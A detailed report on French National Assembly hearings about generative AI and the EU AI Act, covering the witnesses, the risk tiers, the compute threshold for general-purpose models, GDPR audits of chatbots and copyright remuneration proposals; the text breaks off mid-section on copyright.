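# French National Assembly hearings on generative AI and the EU AI Act, 2023–2024

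## Who held the hearings, who was heard and what record survives

Between May 2023 and November 2024, several bodies of the French National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, held hearings on generative artificial intelligence and on the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on AI. Generative AI, which French parliamentary documents abbreviate as IAG, produces text, images, sound or code. The deputies heard academics, regulators, civil servants and companies. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act until December 2023, so the earlier witnesses commented on a draft.

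According to *Les défis de l’intelligence artificielle générative en matière de protection des données* (Pradal and Rambaud, 2024), the Assembly's Law Committee took up the subject because of doubts about whether ChatGPT complied with the GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation. The Californian company OpenAI had released the chatbot in November 2022. Amid these doubts, the Italian data protection authority blocked access to it on 31 March 2023. The authority lifted the block on 28 April, on condition that OpenAI kept working to apply European data protection law.

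The European Commission had proposed the AI Act two years earlier, on 21 April 2021, well before ChatGPT. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted its position in December 2022, about a week after the chatbot's release, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023, according to a letter from the Commission européenne (2024) to the Assembly. The regulation entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Sénat's *Proposition de résolution européenne* (2026) concerns a 2025 Commission proposal to simplify how the rules apply.

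### The bodies and their powers

The Assembly has eight standing committees, which prepare bills for debate in the chamber and monitor the government. They may summon almost anyone they want to hear, and a person who ignores the summons risks a fine of €7,500, according to the Assemblée nationale's September 2023 fact sheet, *Le rôle des commissions permanentes en matière de contrôle du Gouvernement*.

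A fact-finding mission (*mission d'information*) is a small group of deputies that a standing committee assigns to study a question and report back. The rapporteurs lead the work and sign the report. In a two-member mission, one member must come from an opposition group. Philippe Pradal sat with Horizons, part of the governing majority, and Stéphane Rambaud with the Rassemblement national. A mission cannot obtain the powers of an inquiry committee, which can demand documents, inspect them on the spot and hear witnesses who face criminal penalties if they refuse. A standing committee can request those powers for one task and for at most six months, as can OPECST, the parliamentary office for scientific and technological assessment, whose members are deputies and senators.

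The 48 members of the European Affairs Committee all sit on another committee as well, and their main business is EU drafts. The committee can adopt a political opinion (*avis politique*), a non-binding text that goes to the European Commission. Such an opinion commits only the committee, whereas a European resolution expresses the position of the whole Assembly, though it does not bind the government either (Assemblée nationale, 2024). The committee adopted its opinion on the AI Act on 15 November 2023, three weeks before the negotiating session of 6 December. The Commission's reply is dated 3 April 2024, nearly four months after the deal.

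| Date | Body | Chair or rapporteur | Witnesses | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created 3 May 2023, reported 14 February 2024 | Law Committee fact-finding mission | Philippe Pradal and Stéphane Rambaud, rapporteurs | 51 people, named below | Report with witness list, no transcripts |
| 15 November 2023 | European Affairs Committee | Marietta Karamanli, chair; Constance Le Grip, rapporteur | None at the meeting; Le Grip had heard people beforehand | Written minutes and text of the opinion |
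| 7 February 2024 | Culture and Education Committee | Isabelle Rauch, chair | Florence Biot, Daniel Andler, Colin de la Higuera, André Tricot | Video only |
| 14 February 2024 | Law Committee, debate on the mission's report | Sacha Houlié, chair | None | Video only |
| 26 March 2024 | OPECST, with the Senate's foresight delegation | Stéphane Piednoir and Christine Lavarde, chairs | Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot | Written minutes |
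| 15 May 2024 | Foreign Affairs Committee | Jean-Louis Bourlanges, chair | Asma Mhalla and Charles Thibout | Full transcript |
| November 2024 | OPECST, presentation of its AI report | Patrick Chaize, Corinne Narassiguin and Alexandre Sabatou, rapporteurs | None | Written minutes |

### The Law Committee mission

The Law Committee's bureau, its steering group, created the mission five days after ChatGPT became available again in Italy. The mission covered the protection of personal data and the use of content produced by generative AI. The committee was already responsible for data protection and for the questions of civil and criminal liability that generated content raises. No French parliamentary report had yet dealt specifically with generative AI. OPECST, Parliament's technology assessment office, had published a report on AI in general in March 2017, the deputy Cédric Villani had written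 another for the prime minister a year later, and the Senate had debated generative AI on 12 April 2023.

Yaël Braun-Pivet, the Assembly's president, announced the mission on 30 May, at the start of an evening debate on AI. Braun-Pivet (2023), in *Ouverture de la 5e édition de l’Assemblée des idées*, welcomed the guests, described the mission and its two rapporteurs, and then told the audience that ChatGPT had written everything she had just read out. She went on to take the text apart. It had made her greet the "honourable deputies", a formula from English-speaking parliaments, and she concluded that whoever imposes a tool also imposes its language and social norms. What worried her most was the tone, assertive throughout and free of any doubt. (The deputy Brigitte Klinkert repeated the trick in the European Affairs Committee that November.)

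The rapporteurs split their hearings into two phases to avoid a quarrel between technophiles and technophobes. They first heard experts, to learn the state of the technology. Many of these experts, judging the systems of 2023, said that generative AI continued earlier work in AI and was not a technical revolution, though it looked spectacular to the public and might revolutionise some uses.

The second phase turned to government departments, independent authorities and business. Pradal and Rambaud noticed that company representatives already pictured an economy transformed by generative AI, while the administrations preferred to wait and see. Apart from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, the public bodies showed little enthusiasm for helping the mission. The rapporteurs found their replies to the written questionnaires "rather conventional" and their thinking on the effects of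 generative AI still at an early stage. This matters for the report's weight because seven consecutive recommendations (nos. 12 to 18) concern the state's own use of generative AI, a subject on which government services had told the rapporteurs little.

On 25 May 2023 the mission also tried ChatGPT itself, asking whether Saddam Hussein had possessed weapons of mass destruction. ChatGPT gave a long answer, ending with the view that there was no clear consensus. The rapporteurs attributed this to training data that was mostly in English. They had no doubt that a chatbot trained on French texts would have given a firmer no, and they pointed to the French Wikipedia, which listed one version of the claim under conspiracy theories. But they did not test such a chatbot, and a single answer is weak evidence about the cause.

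Before the December agreement, the two deputies travelled to Brussels. They met staff of the European Data Protection Board, two counsellors at France's permanent representation and six people from the Commission. The six included an adviser in the office of the internal market commissioner, Thierry Breton, and Lucilla Sioli, the director responsible for AI. The deputies came back convinced that the problems were global and needed both European and national answers, and they divided their report accordingly.

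Report no. 2207 is dated 14 February 2024 and contains 33 recommendations. The first eight concern Europe and international talks. One calls for willing European states to build an "Airbus" of generative AI together. The other twenty-five are addressed to France. The rapporteurs wanted to turn the CNIL into a high authority that would also oversee generative AI, and to give the public a reliable chatbot on law and administrative matters by 2027. Their last recommendation was that OPECST should follow AI permanently. The Law Committee authorised publication, which does not require endorsing the contents. The Assembly's rules allow a committee to check what has become of such a report's conclusions six months later. That period ended in August 2024, after President Macron had dissolved the Assembly.

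### The witnesses

The list at the end of the report has 51 names. Ten of them stand under the heading "academics", which the rapporteurs used loosely:

- Seven were university researchers or teachers. Hugues Bersini is a computer scientist at the Université libre de Bruxelles, and Alain Goudey, who spoke at the mission's first hearing, is a professor of marketing who specialises in disruptive technologies. Alexandra Bensamoun teaches law at Paris-Saclay, and Asma Mhalla works on the politics and geopolitics of technology. Charles Bouveyron, an applied mathematician, directed the 3IA Côte d'Azur institute. Chloé Clavel (Télécom Paris) studies affective computing, and Laure Soulier (Sorbonne Université) belongs to a machine-learning team.
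- The other three were Patrick Pailloux, a former technical director of the foreign intelligence service; Alexandre Lallet, who had co-written a study of AI in the public sector; and Vincent Lorphelin, who runs think tanks on the digital economy.

Four independent authorities sent ten people between them. Marie-Laure Denis, who chaired the CNIL, came with three colleagues. The other authorities were ARCOM, which regulates broadcasting and online platforms, ARCEP, the telecoms regulator, and the CNCTR, which oversees surveillance by the intelligence services. Ten more witnesses came from the administration: the national coordinator for AI, Guillaume Avrin, and officials from the gendarmerie, the justice ministry's criminal affairs directorate, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and two state digital services.

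Seventeen of the people heard came from business, the largest group. Nine represented the employers' federation Medef and two associations of technology firms, France Digitale and Numeum. The other eight came from Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and Mistral AI, the Paris start-up whose co-founder Arthur Mensch appeared in person. Of these five companies, only Mistral had generative models as its main business. The rapporteurs also heard four people from the national digital council and the standards body AFNOR, and received written contributions from eight others, including Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the media group Vivendi.

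OpenAI, whose product had prompted the hearings, is not on the list of witnesses, and neither is Google. The witness closest to OpenAI was Microsoft, then its main backer. The list records only who attended, so OpenAI may have declined an invitation or never received one. A third of the witnesses came from business, but the organisations that most often argue against business were absent. The list includes no trade unions, consumer associations, authors' societies or digital-rights groups such as La Quadrature du Net, although the report discusses job losses, class actions, copyright and surveillance powers.

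### What can still be read or watched

The later hearings are the best documented. The Foreign Affairs Committee's round table has a full transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 55* (2024). One of its two speakers, Mhalla, had already appeared before the Law Committee mission and at Braun-Pivet's debate, but this transcript is where her remarks can be read at length. OPECST's hearing of Aghion and Bouverot, who co-chaired a government commission on AI, also has written minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 188* (2024). According to the Assemblée nationale's minutes of the meeting where OPECST presented its own report, a fourth rapporteur, Huguette Tiegna, did not sign it because she had lost her seat in July 2024 and only sitting members may sign.

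The European Affairs Committee's meeting survives in two written versions that do not quite agree. Le Grip (2023), in *L’harmonisation des règles concernant l’intelligence artificielle*, published the text of her presentation with the debate and the opinion. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 50* (2023) is the official minutes. According to her text, everyone she had heard confirmed that the AI Act and the GDPR would fit together well, but according to the minutes, they stressed that a good fit was essential, which is a weaker statement. Her text also supports excluding military AI from the regulation, as the AI Act does, while in the minutes she tells the committee that the draft prohibits it. Neither version names the people she consulted, so readers cannot check with them what they said.

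The discussions at two February 2024 meetings survive only on video. The Culture and Education Committee held a round table on schools and AI on 7 February. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2024), it lasted just under two hours and brought together Florence Biot, a deputy director for digital matters at the education ministry, the philosopher and mathematician Daniel Andler, the computer scientist Colin de la Higuera and the cognitive psychologist André Tricot. The Law Committee debated the Pradal–Rambaud report a week later. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 51* (2024) lists fifty members present at the sitting, which ran from 9:00 to 10:25, but does not record what they said. Both sets of minutes print a short link to the recording on the Assembly's video portal. If a link fails, readers can search for the recording by committee name and date.

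The mission's own hearings are the main gap in the record. The witness list has no dates or links, and it is unclear which hearings, if any, the Assembly filmed. The Assemblée nationale states that committee hearings are generally open to the press and broadcast live on its website, but two rapporteurs receiving witnesses are not a committee. Anyone searching the portal for these sessions has only the witnesses' names and the mission's title to search by.

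What the witnesses told the mission therefore survives mainly in paraphrases by Pradal and Rambaud. The rapporteurs name some speakers, such as Bersini, who argued that it was futile to forbid an AI to produce results that would be discriminatory under the law. He reasoned that if a system predicts that male students are more likely than female students to fail a course, the authorities can use the prediction to correct the disparity. Other speakers are left anonymous, including an expert who said that machine translation had advanced faster than ever since mathematical calculation replaced linguistics. Written replies are better preserved, and the rapporteurs quote the justice ministry's directly.

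Lorphelin, one of the witnesses, addressed a long paper to the mission, *Rapport intermédiaire sur la rémunération des auteurs et ayant-droits*, with contributions from eight companies and associations. It proposed a levy on the turnover of generative AI firms to pay authors. The paper is not on the mission's list of written contributions, but it survives on the website of Keyrus, which contributed to it.

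Mensch's testimony to the mission has no such substitute. The only record of his words to deputies comes from a later hearing, on 12 May 2026, when an inquiry committee on France's digital dependence questioned him and Mistral's public affairs director. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) covers that hearing in about twenty pages.

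## Should the AI Act regulate the technology or its uses?

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk their use creates. It also has separate rules for companies that make general-purpose models, the large models that can perform many different tasks. The Commission's April 2021 draft contained only the risk categories. After ChatGPT appeared, negotiators had to decide whether the law should also regulate the models themselves, and French deputies, officials and companies took part in that debate.

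### The risk tiers and the general-purpose rules

Pradal and Rambaud described four tiers of risk:

| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by governments; voice-assisted toys that encourage dangerous behaviour | Ban |
| High | Exam marking, CV sorting, credit checks, robot-assisted surgery, checks on travel documents | Assessment before sale and entry in an EU database |
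| Limited | Chatbots | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal or none | Video games, spam filters | Free use |

Most systems in use in the EU belong to the lowest tier, which has far fewer requirements than the high-risk tier. The maker of a high-risk system must assess and reduce the risks, use good training data, keep logs, write detailed documentation, arrange for human oversight and reach a high level of robustness, security and accuracy.

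A general-purpose model does not fit easily into this table, because it has no particular use until someone builds a product on it. The final Act therefore gives the model's maker duties regardless of use. Makers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties in most cases. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its maker must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

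### The argument on each side

Supporters of rules for models reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Many companies build products on the same model, so one flaw can spread to all of them.
2. Some flaws arise during training. Pradal and Rambaud gave the example of human raters who score a model's answers and pass on their own biases without meaning to.
3. Only the maker knows enough about the training to find and correct such flaws.
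4. The maker should therefore have duties before anyone knows what the model will be used for.

Guillaume Avrin, the national coordinator for AI, put the opposing view to the Law Committee mission. The rapporteurs paraphrase him in one sentence, with health as his only example, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct:

1. Harm occurs when someone uses a system for a purpose.
2. The same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, such as health care.
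3. The strictness of the rules should match the possible harm.
4. The rules should therefore depend on the use, whatever technology lies behind it.

On this view, a chatbot that advises patients needs closer checks than one that makes up stories for a toy. But toys can also be unsafe, and those that encourage dangerous behaviour are banned. This ban supports Avrin's principle because it depends on what the toy does, whatever technology is inside it.

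The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Avrin's argument is a good reason not to put every generative system in the high-risk tier. It is a weaker reason to exempt makers from all duties, because a hospital that buys a chatbot cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. The tiers also deal poorly with misuse. A person who uses a general chatbot to write a fraudulent email is not operating a high-risk system, such as one for recruitment or credit, and the chatbot's maker may be the only company able to prevent this misuse.

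The mission's report contains both views without reconciling them. Pradal and Rambaud concluded from their hearings that generative AI is "intrinsically neutral" and that its effects depend entirely on how people use it. A few pages later, they explained how the choice of training data and raters biases a model's answers before anyone uses it.

### What the European Parliament had voted for

Pradal and Rambaud wrongly state that the European Parliament had placed all generative AI in the high-risk tier. The text that Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 dealt with foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called, in a separate article. According to one of its recitals, the new duties did not amount to treating these models as high-risk.

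Parliament's version still required makers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check their data sources, document the model and register it. Makers of generative models also had to disclose that content came from a machine, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data. Marie-Laure Denis of the CNIL said this version imposed transparency duties on foundation models. That is closer to the text than the mission's description, though it leaves out the duty to reduce risks.

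The mission's mistake probably comes from a phrase about "specific risks of manipulation", which the rapporteurs quoted to support their claim. They attributed it to Parliament's version of the regulation, but it comes from the explanatory memorandum, which the Commission wrote in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The phrase introduces the transparency rules for chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes, and the longer passage the rapporteurs quote from the same memorandum also concerns only transparency.

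The rapporteurs report that Avrin criticised the decision to class all generative AI as risky, but Parliament had not made that decision. The rapporteurs do not record his view of the option under negotiation, which was separate, lighter duties for makers, and this limits what his objection proves.

### The Assembly's opinion of November 2023

In her draft opinion to the European Affairs Committee, Constance Le Grip argued that rules for foundation models should rest on proven risks. She said excessive constraints would apply too early in the value chain, the series of steps from the model to the finished product, and could stop a European industry from emerging. She also wanted lighter obligations for start-ups than for the digital giants.

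Le Grip's demand for proven risks was hard to meet, since the public had known ChatGPT for less than a year and some risks would not have had time to appear. She partly allowed for this by asking for an early revision date for the Act. The demand appears only in her written text. In the official minutes of the Assemblée nationale, she asks more mildly that the rules for very large systems not prevent a European industry from developing.

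None of the other deputies took up foundation models. They argued about regulation in general:

- Laurence Cristol (Renaissance, the president's party) said that start-ups needed rules because they needed legal certainty.
- Alexandre Sabatou (Rassemblement national) called the Act progress and recalled that his group had voted for it in the European Parliament, but he wanted France and the EU to stop obsessing about regulation and invest. Otherwise Europeans might end up using American and Chinese systems that were more powerful and ignored European rules, and so lose twice.
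- Manuel Bompard (La France insoumise) objected to the draft's call for a "flexible framework" for European companies, which he saw as cut-price regulation.
- Vincent Seitlinger (Les Républicains) doubted that the Act would have any hold on American and Chinese services. Le Grip replied that every company operating in Europe would have to comply, though she admitted that enforcing the existing digital laws was already a fight.

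Bompard proposed three amendments. The committee rejected one that would have deleted a paragraph accepting police use of AI and another that would have requested better protection of workers' data. The third replaced the "flexible framework" with support for European companies. The committee accepted it after adding that this support must respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Sabatou complained that deputies had received the draft only twenty-four hours earlier and that many more would have liked to amend it.

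The final text, the Assemblée nationale's *Avis politique sur le règlement établissant des règles harmonisées concernant l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), supports the risk-based approach and calls for a revision clause, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) and compliance criteria that reflect a company's size. It mentions generative AI only once, in a paragraph on copyright, and does not mention foundation models. The committee's opinion to the Commission therefore omitted Le Grip's most specific argument about these models.

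Yet foundation models were about to become the hardest point of the negotiations. Le Grip's list of unsettled questions included the future European AI office and police use, but not the models. In the same month, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. The three governments argued, much as Avrin had, that the risks lay in the applications rather than the technology. They proposed that makers follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first. The French government thus took a firm position on a question that the Assembly's committee had left out of its opinion.

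### The December compromise and the 10^25 threshold

The compromise reached in December 2023 imposed some duties on every maker of a general-purpose model, which the three governments had resisted, but applied the heavier ones only to models with systemic risk. Pradal and Rambaud approved of this because it put the burden on the large companies already in the market and spared newcomers.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the more heavily regulated category if its training took a total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, with numbers that can have decimals.

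A common rule of thumb gives the total:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of words on which it trains. The 6 is there because, for each parameter and token, training takes about two operations to compute a prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

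6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

This is below the threshold. For a model with 405 billion parameters and the same number of tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

This is more than three times the threshold. Meta released models of about these two sizes in 2024. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model could also cross it with the same number of parameters if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

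The threshold is a rule about technology because it depends on the computing effort used to train a model, not on what people do with it. Computing effort is an imperfect proxy for capability, since a better training method can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations and leave it below the threshold. The rapporteurs saw this difficulty and warned that a standard tied to a particular technology would have to keep up with progress. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold or place a model below it in the more heavily regulated category. Makers of models above the threshold can argue that their model does not belong in that category.

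### The mission's recommendations

The mission published its report two months after the deal, but several of its proposals still respond to the earlier negotiations. Recommendations 3 to 7 concern the design of European rules:

- **No. 3:** apply different constraints to AI depending on whether member states or private actors use it.
- **No. 4:** consider how many people a generative system reaches, and whether it is systemic, before giving it a risk level.
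- **No. 5:** require generative services offered in the EU to respect the GDPR and broad, technologically neutral principles.
- **No. 6:** add soft law (guidance without binding force) and internal compliance programmes to the binding rules.
- **No. 7:** leave member states enough discretion to support innovation.

Recommendation 4 has the weakest basis, since Pradal and Rambaud justified it by saying, mistakenly, that the EU seemed to want all generative AI in the high-risk tier. Their economic argument does not depend on that error. They argued that companies that built their models before the rules existed keep their lead, while newcomers have to pay for certification first. The rapporteurs concluded that checks before sale should cover only the gravest risks. The December deal already reflected part of this reasoning by using a measure of scale to decide which makers had the heavier duties.

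Recommendation 3 would make the rules depend on who uses a system. France's representatives in Brussels had told the rapporteurs that Parliament's text might take away tools that states already had, for example to detect child abuse images online. The rapporteurs were also thinking of biometrics and video surveillance, and thought the risks would be limited if the state's use was strictly regulated and regularly checked. Bompard had argued the opposite in the European Affairs Committee, citing warnings from the CNIL and the UN about general surveillance. If risk depends on use, a police force that identifies people in the street may need stricter rules than a shop, so the use-based approach does not support the rapporteurs' position here.

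Recommendation 6 stemmed from a fear that binding law would be too rigid for an unpredictable field. The rapporteurs modelled compliance programmes on anti-corruption and environmental law, where companies map their risks, assess their business partners and set up internal controls. The standards body AFNOR told them that precise standards for robustness, confidentiality and cybersecurity were feasible. Recommendation 7 reflected a worry about competition between countries, and the rapporteurs pointed to the United Kingdom, which had decided in March 2023 to loosen its data protection rules.

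The two men signed the same recommendations but disagreed about why Europe regulates. Rambaud saw the wish to regulate as a sign that the EU had fallen behind in digital technology and could not support innovation effectively. Pradal thought the EU had been prudent, out of concern for personal data, and that ambitious regulation would help the serious competitors emerging, particularly in France. He also hoped other countries would copy the AI Act, as many had copied the GDPR. Their recommendations are consistent with either explanation, which may be why the disagreement did not prevent a joint report.

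### The Commission's reply and Breton's hearing

The European Commission answered Le Grip's opinion on 3 April 2024, in a letter signed by its executive vice-president, Maroš Šefčovič, and by Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market. The Commission treated the opinion as the whole Assembly's, although only a committee had adopted it, and agreed with nearly all of it. It said the Act would provide regulatory sandboxes and reduce the burden on small companies and start-ups. Makers of existing and new general-purpose models would have to give information to the companies building on them, which the Commission said would help with copyright. The Commission also promised regular reviews and mentioned its powers to adapt the rules through delegated acts. Le Grip had already pointed out that such acts can change only the non-essential parts of a law.

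The letter does not mention systemic risk or the threshold. Deputies heard about the models and the threshold on 30 April 2024, when Breton appeared before the Foreign Affairs Committee (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Thierry Breton*, 2024). He said the Commission had proposed rules based only on risk, and Parliament had added the part on very large models. This is broadly right, though the Council's December 2022 version already had provisions on general-purpose AI.

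Other parts of his account were less accurate. Breton told the deputies that the Act banned the use of AI in recruitment and health, but it classifies most of these uses as high-risk, so companies may sell such systems if they meet the Act's conditions. When Olivier Véran, a former health minister, asked about transhumanism and the race to "augment" human beings, Breton replied that the Act covered all models needing more than 10^25 operations and would therefore probably cover these applications. The Act also imposes duties on providers of smaller models, and exceeding the threshold does not trigger a ban on any application.

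He said the Commission could not foresee everything that people would invent, and that the new AI Office, with its scientific advisers, would propose adjustments as problems appeared. If necessary, he said, the EU could add specific laws to the general framework.

### Mistral's part in the debate

Mistral AI had a direct interest in the outcome because it made generative models. No record survives of what its co-founder Arthur Mensch told the mission, but in November 2023 he wrote on X that the Act should regulate applications in proportion to their risk. He argued that a model, like an engine or a programming language, had no use of its own to regulate.

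Mensch also testified at two later hearings. Senators heard him on 22 May 2024, too late to change the text of the Act, which the Council had finally approved the day before. The Assembly's inquiry committee questioned him on 12 May 2026, when the company he headed was subject to the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, which had begun to apply nine months earlier.

Cédric O testified on 13 May 2026 about his role at Mistral. He had been secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022, then became an adviser to the company and a shareholder. He and Mensch both sat on the committee on generative AI that the French government set up in September 2023. Pradal and Rambaud recommended that committee's expertise for a future AI ambassador.

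These links explain why critics suspected Mistral of shaping France's position in Brussels, but they do not prove that it did. Avrin and Le Grip made similar arguments without any known stake in the company, and Germany and Italy took the same position as France. An argument that benefits a company can still be correct, but deputies had reason to ask who was making it and what that person stood to gain.

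### What applies in late 2026

The rules for models came last in the negotiations but took effect before most of the rules for high-risk uses. In December 2026 the position is as follows:

- **In force since 2 February 2025:** the bans on unacceptable uses.
- **In force since 2 August 2025:** the duties of general-purpose model makers, including the extra duties for systemic risk. Makers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line.
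- **In force since 2 August 2026:** the Commission's power to fine those makers, and the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine.
- **Postponed:** the high-risk duties. For listed uses such as recruitment, education and credit, the date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, it has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

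The delay follows from the simplification plan the Commission proposed in November 2025. Makers of general-purpose models already have duties under the Act, but because of the delay, a company that builds such a model into a medical device does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. Avrin thought this kind of use should determine the rules.

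## Personal data, copyright and liability: who should police the models?

Marie-Laure Denis, who chaired the CNIL, told the Law Committee mission on 11 September 2023 how somebody could check whether AI companies follow the rules. The CNIL published her opening statement.

### Three levels of audit

Denis (2023), in *Intelligence artificielle et protection des données personnelles*, said that inspectors would have to examine a system like ChatGPT at three levels:

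- **The chat application.** Users should know what happens to the text they type. They should be able to object to its reuse and get access to it.
- **The training data.** People who appear in the data should be able to see, correct and delete what concerns them, even if the developer copied it from public web pages. Ideally, the developer also informs them.
- **The underlying model.** Access and objection need some practical equivalent here. Correction, Denis said, was technically impossible, because it would require retraining the whole model.

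Pradal and Rambaud's typical example of when someone would want to use these rights is a false biography of a person who appears in the training data but is not famous. The model has a few facts about the person and fills the gaps with whatever is statistically likely. This happened in 2024 to a Norwegian man with no public role who asked ChatGPT who he was. It gave his home town and number of children correctly, but said he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The privacy organisation noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on his behalf in March 2025.

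Here is what his rights could achieve at each level:

| Level | Access | Objection | Rectification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat application | A copy of his own conversations | No reuse of what he typed | A filter can block the false answer, but the model stays the same |
| Training data | The developer can search for his name | The developer can leave out pages about him next time | The developer can correct a false page, if there is one |
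| Model | There is no file on him to hand over; he can only ask questions and see what comes out | No reliable way to take him out of a trained model | Complete retraining, or an added module that corrects errors |

The last row follows from the way training spreads what a model learns across its parameters. Denis said that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on hundreds of millions of documents. No single parameter contains the man's family history, and changing the ones that contribute to the false answer can change many other answers. The surest way to remove a document's influence is to retrain the model without it.

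Even that would fix only some errors. If a web page had called the man a murderer, a model trained without that page would no longer have that source. But if every page about him was accurate and the model combined them wrongly, the data contains nothing to correct, and a new model could make the same mistake. Deleting accurate pages might make errors more likely, since Pradal and Rambaud report that the risk of invention is greatest where data is scarce.

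Denis went too far in calling correction impossible. Developers can train a finished model further on corrected examples, and by 2023 researchers had published methods for editing single facts, though these sometimes disturb other answers. Her alternative, the correction module, also has drawbacks. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had earlier falsely described as a convicted criminal. Such a filter blocks the false claim, but it also blocks true statements about him and about anyone else with his name.

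### What the data protection authorities have concluded since

Denis told the deputies that the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities coordinate, had set up a task force on ChatGPT. The task force reported in May 2024 that companies cannot excuse a breach of the GDPR by saying that compliance is technically impossible. Warning users that answers may be wrong is not enough either, because the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate.

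In December 2024 the Board considered whether a trained model itself contains personal data. It concluded that a model counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract personal data from it, whether through a deliberate attack or ordinary questions. If the model fails this test, the GDPR applies to it as well as to the training data. An authority can then order corrective measures and, in the most serious cases, deletion of the model.

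The CNIL's own recommendations of February 2025 are more accommodating. They treat retraining as an option where it is not disproportionate, and a developer can retrain periodically to handle many requests at once. Where retraining would be disproportionate, filters may be enough, and cost or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request. Under this approach, a filter would probably be enough in the Norwegian man's case.

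### The case for the CNIL and the case against

Pradal and Rambaud wanted the CNIL to lead the regulation of generative AI, mainly because personal data is involved at every stage, from training to what users type and what the system produces. They also thought that only the CNIL had the expertise to judge whether a model complied with the GDPR, and it already handled complaints, investigated companies and imposed penalties. Denis made the same case, citing a 2022 report by the Conseil d'État, which advises the government and is the highest administrative court. European data protection officials told the rapporteurs that authorities like theirs should regulate AI. Denis and these officials may have been right, but they were asking for more power for their own institutions.

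The mission's report contains good reasons for doubt. The CNIL's new AI department had five people, and companies told the rapporteurs that the authority lacked the means to supervise the sector. Denis said that its staff would have to grow. A bigger budget could solve that problem but would not change the reach of data protection law. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, for example, may harm a patient without misusing anyone's data. Pradal and Rambaud also acknowledged that the GDPR cannot require labels on generated content or control the biases that a training method introduces.

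Arcom, the media regulator, was the obvious rival. It already oversaw online platforms in France under the EU's Digital Services Act, and false news and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) spread largely through those platforms. The rapporteurs dealt with this in three recommendations:

- **No. 9:** turn the CNIL into a high authority for data protection and the control of generative AI.
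- **No. 10:** coordinate this authority's work with Arcom's.
- **No. 11:** promote the regulator's role in advising and supporting companies.

Recommendation 11 built on the CNIL's existing practice of running sandboxes and giving individual support to selected companies, including Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source AI. Companies told the mission that they feared breaking rules they did not fully understand, so advice was clearly useful. But an authority that has helped a company design a product may find it awkward to punish the company for it later, and the rapporteurs did not discuss this conflict.

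Two state technical services gave evidence relevant to any regulator. PEReN, the state's digital expertise unit, said that generative AI was harder to inspect than the algorithms of online platforms. AI-written text was very difficult to recognise, though fake images were easier to detect. It was also almost impossible to tell which sources a chatbot had used for an answer without detailed access to its workings. The third level of Denis's audit therefore depends on the developer's cooperation, or on a power to compel it. Pradal and Rambaud concluded that regulators needed access to the models and that providers might have to explain malfunctions themselves.

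ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, warned the mission that using generative AI with sensitive data sends the data outside Europe, where the company running the system can read it or the system may reproduce it for other users. ANSSI therefore forbade such use for defence secrets and for documents marked for restricted distribution. The warning applies to the foreign chatbots that officials could open in a browser, but not to a model that a ministry runs on its own servers. The rapporteurs noted that the tools administrations used mostly kept their data in France. Defence plans need not contain personal data, so this is another risk outside the CNIL's usual work.

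The government instead announced in September 2025 that the DGCCRF, the economy ministry's directorate for consumer protection and fraud control, would coordinate enforcement of the AI Act in France. The CNIL would cover uses such as biometrics, policing, border control and recruitment. Arcom would share responsibility for manipulative systems and deepfake labels with the DGCCRF, while PEReN and ANSSI would give the other authorities technical help. Parliament still had to pass a law to give the authorities their powers.

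The AI Act reserves the task of policing general-purpose models for the European Commission and its AI Office, not these bodies. The CNIL and its European counterparts can still investigate a model under the GDPR, for example if it produces a false biography, but the Commission handles any failure to document that model.

### Copyright: who has to prove what?

Authors face a difficulty similar to the Norwegian man's because they cannot see what a developer used. Two of the mission's witnesses, Vincent Lorphelin and Alexandra Bensamoun, proposed different ways around this.

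In his paper for the mission, Lorphelin proposed that AI companies pay a single percentage of their turnover, whatever they had trained on, much as discotheques pay a percentage of their revenue for music. Collecting societies would distribute the money. He offered two comparisons for the rate without settling on a figure. The economist Ernst Fehr had put the fair share of Google's search revenue for press publishers at 14%, and oil-producing countries took about 15% of the price of a barrel.

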